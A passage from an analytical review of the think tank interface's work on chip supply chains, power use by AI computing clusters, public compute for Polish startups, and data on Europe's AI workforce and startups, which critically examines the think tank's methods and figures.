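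Defence is a small customer for chips. Kleinhans told the American commission in 2022 that governments and armed forces together bought about 1 percent of the world's chips, down from around 30 percent for governments in the 1960s. Their orders can sustain a small specialised fab, but hardly a 2nm one. A second paper from the same foundation, GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026), emphasises 12 to 90nm, the processes that European manufacturers use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* points out that fabs offer little protection against deliberate export restrictions, since a fab in Saxony still needs imported machines and chemicals. The centre would rather ensure that other countries keep needing European technology.

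Subsidies for older processes therefore look defensible on security grounds. Nobody has yet shown who would fill a European 2nm fab.

### China, and advice to two parliaments

Kleinhans and John Lee also studied the Chinese industry in *Mapping China's place in the global semiconductor industry*, going through it one production step at a time and asking what its growth meant for different national interests. Kleinhans took a similar approach in Washington in June 2022, when he told the commission that China was strong in packaging and older chips but weak in design software, equipment and materials. Between early 2017 and early 2022, suppliers shipped $94 billion of chipmaking equipment to China, 2.6 times as much as to the United States, but none of it was for the most advanced processes. He expected other countries to rely more and more on China for older chips. This reliance matters a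 good deal to Europe because its carmakers use those chips.

He asked governments to say whether a policy was meant to protect national security, help the supply chain recover from shocks, or make companies competitive. Moving packaging from China to an allied country helps security, because tampering with a chip is easier during packaging than in the fab. It does little to make world supply more resilient, since packaging is less concentrated than advanced manufacturing. A reserve of neon and other gases would make supply more resilient but do little for security.

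The commission, which advises Congress, had asked for recommendations. Kleinhans had these:

- Set up permanent government units to map the value chain.
- Weigh what export controls cost the country that imposes them. China accounted for over 30 percent of equipment sales, and those sales help pay for the next generation of machines.
- Work with allies instead of trying to make everything in America.
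- Get the industries that buy chips to pay more for a safer supply, because otherwise subsidised fabs will lack orders.

He also wanted the United States and its allies to keep doing a minimum of business with Chinese firms, reasoning that a chokepoint gives no leverage over anyone who no longer depends on it. In October 2022, Washington instead imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and equipment to China.

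A month before the Washington hearing, Kleinhans had appeared at a round table of the Dutch parliament's economic affairs committee on the draft Chips Act. The day's programme, the Tweede Kamer's *Tweede herziene convocatie* (2022), also lists speakers from ASML and NXP. In his *Roundtable Discussion at the Dutch Parliamentary Committee on Economic Affairs* (2022), he criticised, among other things, the Commission's plan to have governments monitor the supply chain.

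Kleinhans set out his alternative that summer in a three-part series. In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* (2022), he and Hess argued that hearings and requests for information are not enough and that governments need to map the chain continuously. He told the Americans that the companies that buy and sell chips should watch for the next shortage. Officials need to know who controls each step of the chain because they decide on export licences, takeovers and subsidies.

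After the round table, members of the liberal VVD party told the Dutch government that every speaker had urged Europe to build on its existing strengths (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Because all the speakers made this point, the VVD's remark is only weak evidence of Kleinhans's own influence.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy made its grant to SNV for reports on the chip supply chain. In 2023 SNV published a data brief on who funds chip startups, with contributions from its Data Science Unit, and a new edition of a study on who develops future chips. *Chip Diplomacy*, by Kleinhans and Hess, followed in October 2023. It analysed technology partnerships, the kind of cooperation with allies that Kleinhans had recommended in Washington.

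### AI clusters and the power grid

In 2025, the Commission planned up to five "AI gigafactories", publicly co-funded sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, which again raised the question of who would use all this capacity. That October, Hess and Felix Sieker argued that the sites would work only if the planners secured enough users from the start. Maria Nowicka then raised the problem of electricity in the paper on computing clusters that interface sent to the German government in May 2026 (number SG2606290039 in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages).

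A cluster of this size draws 100 to 300 megawatts, which is closer to the demand of a large industrial plant than to that of an ordinary data centre. One cabinet of AI servers takes 30 to 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 in older centres. In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, new data centres wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, and up to 13 years in the most congested markets.

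| Proposal | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Separate legal treatment | EU and national rules put large AI clusters in a category of their own |
| Efficiency minimums | Power usage effectiveness below 1.3 from 2027, and only renewable electricity by 2030 |
| Flexible power use | Operators offer a minimum amount of demand each year that they can cut when the grid is short |
| Disclosure | Operators report every quarter how busy their chips are and how much they compute per unit of energy, with minimum levels to follow |
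| Grid checks | Officials examine a cluster's demand, connection and flexibility before they approve or support it |
| Open scheduling | Operators explain in outline how they divide capacity between customers and types of work |

Power usage effectiveness, the standard measure of a site's efficiency, is the electricity the site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.3 means 30 percent extra for cooling and other overheads. It doesn't show whether the computers are doing anything useful. Nowicka compares two clusters that each draw 300 megawatts around the clock, or about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year. Large training runs keep the chips in the first cluster 85 percent busy, while many small customers keep those in the second 40 percent busy. The first does about twice the work, but both could earn the same efficiency label.

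Computing clusters are often underused, and those with many customers typically run at 30 to 40 percent of capacity. During training, chips wait for data and for one another. When a finished model serves users, the operator must size the cluster for the busiest hour, and demand for coding assistants can be thirty times higher at its peak than at night.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), from the technology industry's lobby group, opposes minimum performance standards for now because the EU lacks several years of baseline data. The objection is reasonable, since only 36 percent of the data centres required to report took part in the EU's first survey. But the lack of data is also a reason to start with disclosure, as Nowicka does for utilisation.

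She suggests measuring TFLOPS per megawatt-hour, but that measure needs correcting first. TFLOPS normally means trillions of operations per second, which is a speed, so dividing it by the energy used would give a cluster a worse score simply for running longer. She presumably means total operations per megawatt-hour. Two of the proposals are also in tension, because an operator who cuts power to help the grid leaves chips idle and so lowers the cluster's utilisation. The rules would have to exclude those hours.

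AI clusters seem able to vary their power use. In a British trial, one cut its use by 10 to 40 percent over ten hours while keeping its most urgent work at 99 percent of normal performance. Training can wait until power is plentiful, such as on a windy night, though operators dislike interrupting it and prefer to use batteries or their own generators. Answering users has to happen immediately, and it is a growing share of the work.

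In June 2026, a month after interface sent the study, the European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty with a roadmap for AI in the energy sector. Fourteen associations signed a declaration on fitting data centres into the energy system, according to the Commission's *Flagship projects AI grids and data centre sustainability* (2026). The Commission was still preparing its rating scheme for data centres, as The Next Web reported in *EU tells Big Tech to align AI data centres with climate goals*.

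### Would Polish startups use public computers?

The EU has also selected nineteen smaller "AI factories", public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and companies use them. Research institutions dominated the thirteen that interface examined in October 2025, so it was unclear how well they would suit business. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (Króliński and Lemke, 2026) examines this question in Poland, which has two of the factories. It draws on ten interviews of about 45 minutes each, with five startups, four industry or research bodies and the operator of the Kraków factory. Three of the startups work in health, one in space and one in defence.

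All five startups named the cost of computing as a constraint, and four of them wanted public machines mainly for training. None was building a large language model. One wanted a decision on an application within two to four weeks. Six of the ten interviewees worried about protecting their intellectual property, and six said a lack of usable data held them back, a problem that a supercomputer alone will not fix. One startup had already given up on data centres and bought its own machines, because they were cheaper and kept its data in-house.

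Króliński and Lemke also found that the startups cared less about whether a provider was European than about the contract terms: who owns the results, where the data stays, and whether an outsider can audit security. Most would probably accept an American cloud company if it offered good terms on these points. The EU's sovereignty plans, by contrast, put more weight on who the provider is.

The operator wants to give startups free access, but so far it can do so only for the EU-funded half of the capacity. Poland hasn't settled how its own half can comply with state-aid rules. Króliński and Lemke recommend an EU template for complying with those rules, as well as published service standards, written guarantees on data and ownership, and software that lets a company move to a commercial cloud when it outgrows the factory.

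They conclude that demand for public computing is real, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Neither Polish factory was running yet, so the startups were describing what they expected to need, and it is easy to express interest in a free service. The interviews are useful for identifying conditions that would put startups off. But they don't include an estimate of how many hours of computing Polish companies would use, so we can't tell from them whether the two factories would be underused or have to turn applicants away.

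## What do its data show about AI workers and startups in Europe?

Official statistics rarely count AI specialists separately from other technology workers, so ministers have little information about how many there are or where they trained. Since 2024 interface has tried to fill this gap with data on the careers of more than a million people, and in 2026 it examined startups in a similar way.

The Data Science Unit supplies the evidence on AI workers and startups. It was active by 2023, when it worked on the brief about chip startups. interface doesn't list the unit among its five programmes, and the unit seems to work mainly for the other teams. For the first study of AI migration, the data scientist Laurenz Hemmen analysed the data and a policy researcher wrote the paper. Ruggero Marino Lazzaroni did the analysis for several later studies. Siddhi Pal leads the programme on AI and labour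 markets, according to an interview in the newsletter Workcode.

### Who counts as an AI professional?

interface's *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024) used data from the networking site LinkedIn, which counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI skills or hold a job that usually requires them. The skills include machine learning and computer vision, but also data structures, which most programmers learn.

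Later studies used data from Revelio Labs, which collects public career profiles and job adverts. For *AI's Missing Link*, Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza (2024) started with 659 million people. They kept anyone who had ever held a job with "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI" in the title, or who had one of eleven skills, such as deep learning. This left 1,587,621 people. Some 63 percent qualified through skills alone, and in about half of those cases Revelio had predicted the skill from the rest of the profile. When the team looked up a random 100 people online, it could not confirm 16, partly because people change or delete their profiles. It had no good way to measure how many AI workers it had missed.

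A salesperson who once listed machine learning as a skill could therefore count as an AI professional. interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) addressed this by dividing the pool into three tiers. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned each profile to a tier, with 80 percent accuracy on 100 profiles that people had classified.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Germany, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or with an interest in AI but other work | nearly 25,000 |
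| 1 | Software developers and data scientists who use basic machine learning at most | over 75,000 |
| 2 | Researchers and engineers who work with deep learning | over 17,000 |

Germany has about 117,000 AI professionals if all three tiers count, but only 17,000 if the term means people who develop or apply advanced methods. interface usually leads with the larger number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that any estimate of the AI workforce depends on the definition used.

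### How many come from abroad?

On its AI web page, interface puts the average share of foreign nationals among the EU's AI professionals at 30 percent, without a source or method. The closest figure in its studies is 37 percent, from the LinkedIn data. The calculation went like this:

1. LinkedIn selected the members who met its definition of AI talent.
2. It left out those who listed no bachelor's degree.
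3. It counted the others as foreign if they took that degree outside the country where they now work.
4. interface averaged the national percentages, with more weight for countries with larger populations.

The data classify workers by where they studied, not by nationality, so a German who studied in London and came home counts as foreign, and an Indian who moved to Munich at eighteen to study counts as German. If 370 of 1,000 AI workers have foreign degrees, perhaps 50 of the other 630 are foreigners who studied locally, since about 8 percent of bachelor's students in OECD countries are international. For 300 of the 1,000 to be foreign nationals, about 120 of the 370 would have to be citizens who studied abroad or foreigners who have since naturalised. That is possible, but it is almost a third of the workers with foreign degrees.

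Missing profiles could change the figure just as much. In a workforce of 700 locals and 300 foreigners, the data would show 39 percent foreigners if 90 percent of the foreigners but only 60 percent of the locals had public profiles. If those rates were reversed, the data would show 22 percent. The web page also treats the 30 percent as dependence on workers from outside the EU, although foreign nationals include EU citizens working in another member state, such as a Greek in Munich.

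interface's results for Germany differ widely:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, May 2024 | 45% took their first degree abroad |
| Revelio Labs, April 2024 | 46% trained in Germany, which leaves up to 54% from abroad |
| Revelio Labs, September 2025 | 49.8% trained in Germany, which leaves up to 50.2% from abroad |
| Revelio Labs, September 2025, by state | at most 38% from abroad in any state |

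The two national Revelio figures come from interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), and the state figures from its *Germany's AI Divide* (2026). They conflict, because half of the country's AI workers can't have trained abroad if no state exceeds 38 percent. Possibly many profiles list no degree and the national study kept them in its total, but interface doesn't reconcile the figures. It still seems safe to conclude that AI workers are more international than other workers, since foreign nationals made up only about 15 percent of all employees in Germany in 2023.

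### Movement between countries

To track migration, interface looks for people who change the location on their profile. Of the six countries in its 2024 study, only France lost more AI workers than it gained between January and early June of that year. Germany gained overall, with many arrivals from India, but lost people to Switzerland, Britain and especially the United States. By September 2025 more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in interface's data.

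interface also found that more of Europe's AI workers had trained in the country where they worked. In Finland their share rose from 50.2 to 59.1 percent between April 2024 and September 2025. interface attributes such gains to investment in AI education, but seventeen months is too short for new degree courses to have had that effect. Fewer arrivals from abroad or a change in who keeps a profile could have produced the same result.

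Rankings by country need similar care because the data cover some countries much better than others. Ireland has 4.19 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, Switzerland 3.25 and Luxembourg 3.18, and Amsterdam ranks fourth among the world's cities. Revelio's 2024 data covered 89 percent of the Dutch labour force, 77 percent of the Irish and 64 percent of the Swiss, but only 25 percent of the German, perhaps because Germans worry more about privacy. Pal and colleagues assume that most AI workers have a public profile even in countries where few other people do. If that is wrong, the rankings partly reflect how willing people are to put their careers online.

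### Women in AI

Pal and colleagues found that women made up 22 percent of AI professionals worldwide and less than 14 percent of senior executives in the field. Women's share of AI professionals was over 40 percent in Latvia and Finland, but only 20.3 percent in Germany and 22.4 percent in Sweden, although both do well in general rankings of gender equality. Among large European hubs, Milan had the highest share at 30.7 percent and Frankfurt the lowest at 19 percent. Revelio infers gender from first names using census data, a method that works badly for rare names.

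The 2026 update added the tiers. In the EU countries it covered, women held 36.7 percent of tier 0 roles, 24.9 percent of tier 1 roles and 20.9 percent of tier 2 roles. This pattern is credible because women are also a minority among computing graduates. The changes over time are harder to trust. In Germany, women's share of tier 2 fell from 21.4 to 19.3 percent. The 2025 framework relied on samples of 1,000 people per country. A German sample of that size would include about 150 people in tier 2, giving a margin of error of around six percentage points on women's share. If the update used similar samples, the two-point drop could easily be chance.

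The German baseline is also odd. In the 2026 study's figures for 2024, women made up at least 21.4 percent of every tier, so their overall share can't have been the 20.3 percent that interface had published for the same year. The method must have changed between the two studies.

In France, women's share of AI workers rose in tiers 1 and 2. interface cautioned that this could have happened without any more French women entering the field, because fewer foreign workers were arriving and those workers are mostly men.

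### Germany's two AI economies

*Germany's AI Divide*, published in September 2026, breaks down the 117,000 AI professionals by state and industry, and adds data from the company database Dealroom on 2,469 AI startups. Bavaria has the most professionals (about 29,500), followed by Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia. Berlin has the highest density, with 407 per 100,000 inhabitants, nearly double Bavaria's. It also has 808 of the startups.

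Carmakers, industrial manufacturers and electronics firms employ about 15 percent of the AI workforce, mostly in the south. Foreign-trained workers make up 38 percent of the AI workforce in Berlin but under a quarter in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the largest economy. interface concludes that Germany is good at attracting foreigners to its startup hubs but worse at getting them into industry. It recommends help with German at work, public services in English and more housing, and wants the government to judge its success by how many people remain after five years. The data fit this argument but don't prove it, because they can't be used to track whether a person moves from a Berlin startup to a factory in Stuttgart.

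interface also sees a shortage in healthcare, a priority of the national AI strategy, where only about 3,500 AI professionals work. That may understate the effort. Someone who writes diagnostic software for a technology company could easily count under IT services, and health is the second most common focus of the German startups in the same study.

The sector figures contain errors. In the main analysis, IT services has about 27,000 AI professionals and education has 11,000, but the recommendations attribute the 27,000 figure to education. interface also says IT services, education and research together make up about a quarter of the workforce, but its numbers add up to 40 percent.

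### What the startups do

Lemke (2026), in *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, analysed 24,468 AI startups in the EU, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, all founded since 2012. She took the list from Dealroom, removed 5,171 companies whose websites no longer seemed active, and sorted the rest into 24 markets with the help of a language model. The model agreed with a human coder in 76 percent of cases, and two human coders agreed with each other in 81 percent. These are the EU's five largest markets:

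| Market | Startups in the EU | Startups in the US |
|---|---|---|
| General business software | 33% | 51% |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 34% | 49% |
| Manufacturing and supply chains | 45% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 47% |
| Research and development tools | 29% | 57% |

Lemke measured national strengths by dividing each market's share of a country's AI startups by its share across the EU. About 10 percent of German AI startups work on manufacturing, compared with a little over 6 percent in the EU, which gives a ratio of 1.57. Among the six EU countries with the most AI startups, only Germany had a ratio above 1.5 in any market, which she treats as a strong specialisation. The EU's AI startups are also scattered, with a quarter of them in the five largest hubs (Paris, Berlin, Amsterdam, Munich and Stockholm), while the San Francisco Bay Area alone has a third of the American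 ones.

These figures count companies, so a three-person firm counts as much as Mistral, the French developer of large models. The startups describe themselves as AI companies, and Lemke had no way to check how much AI they use. She also has no data on China, the main rival in manufacturing. Dealroom covers Europe better than America, and if it missed one in seven American manufacturing startups, the EU's lead would disappear.

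### Applied AI or European frontier models?

Lemke argues that Europe can compete by using AI in industries where it is already strong, not only by building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. European engineering firms have factory data that developers of industrial robots need and foreign rivals can't easily copy. EPIC's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) similarly argues that most of the economic gains from AI come from its spread through firms and sectors rather than from breakthroughs at the frontier.

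The argument for European frontier models is mainly about dependence. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, and 83 percent of it goes to American providers. A Munich startup that runs its factory software on an American model, for example, needs the model's provider to keep selling to it at a price it can afford. The EU's AI Office has also collected the views of more than 100 experts on how Europe could strengthen its position in frontier AI. The experts expect frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026).

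Lemke acknowledges that her results make the applied route look hard too, because American startups outnumber European ones in four of the five markets. After ChatGPT came out, the number of new EU startups rose from 142 to 349 a year in business software and from 38 to 55 in manufacturing. Business-software startups depend most on general-purpose models, and model developers such as Anthropic now compete with them for customers. Manufacturing startups still use many other kinds of AI, so the applied strategy makes most sense for them. But startup counts don't show whether a European frontier model would be worth its cost.

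### Advice on skills, and who has used the data

On 9 April 2025, the day the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, Pal published *The Talent Domain*, a response to the plan's measures to keep, attract and retrain AI specialists. Three months later, *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), which interface wrote with CEPS, a Brussels think tank, compared the supply of AI workers with demand. It drew on 71.6 million online job adverts from May 2023 to April 2024, of which about 0.6 million mentioned at least one of 251 AI skills. For workers, the study used a language model to classify each person's whole profile. Some of any mismatch between supply and demand may therefore come from the difference in methods.

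The skills paper that interface sent to members of the Bundestag and two ministries in February 2026 was about the green economy. According to the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, interface called for training in digital skills for workers in fields such as waste management and recycling. It also proposed adding skills that are both green and digital to ESCO, the EU's standard classification of skills and jobs. The German ministries could only press the European Commission to make that change, because the Commission runs ESCO. In a study on the same subject, interface found that only a third of Europe's AI workers had at least five of the 604 green skills in ESCO.

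After its work on specialists, interface turned to other employees in August 2026 with a framework for AI literacy at work. It had already noted in its study with CEPS that, under the AI Act, people who use AI are expected to understand the basics of how it works and where it fails.

The data have reached an audience close to EU policy. The EIT Deep Tech Talent Initiative, a training programme of an EU innovation body, summarised the gender study in *Why the future of tech needs more women* and the three tiers in *Redefining the global AI talent race*. This publicity doesn't show that officials used the numbers in a decision. Euronews (2026) covered the April 2026 study but reported that the Netherlands had the most AI engineers in the EU. In the study, the Netherlands has the most per inhabitant, but Germany has more in total.
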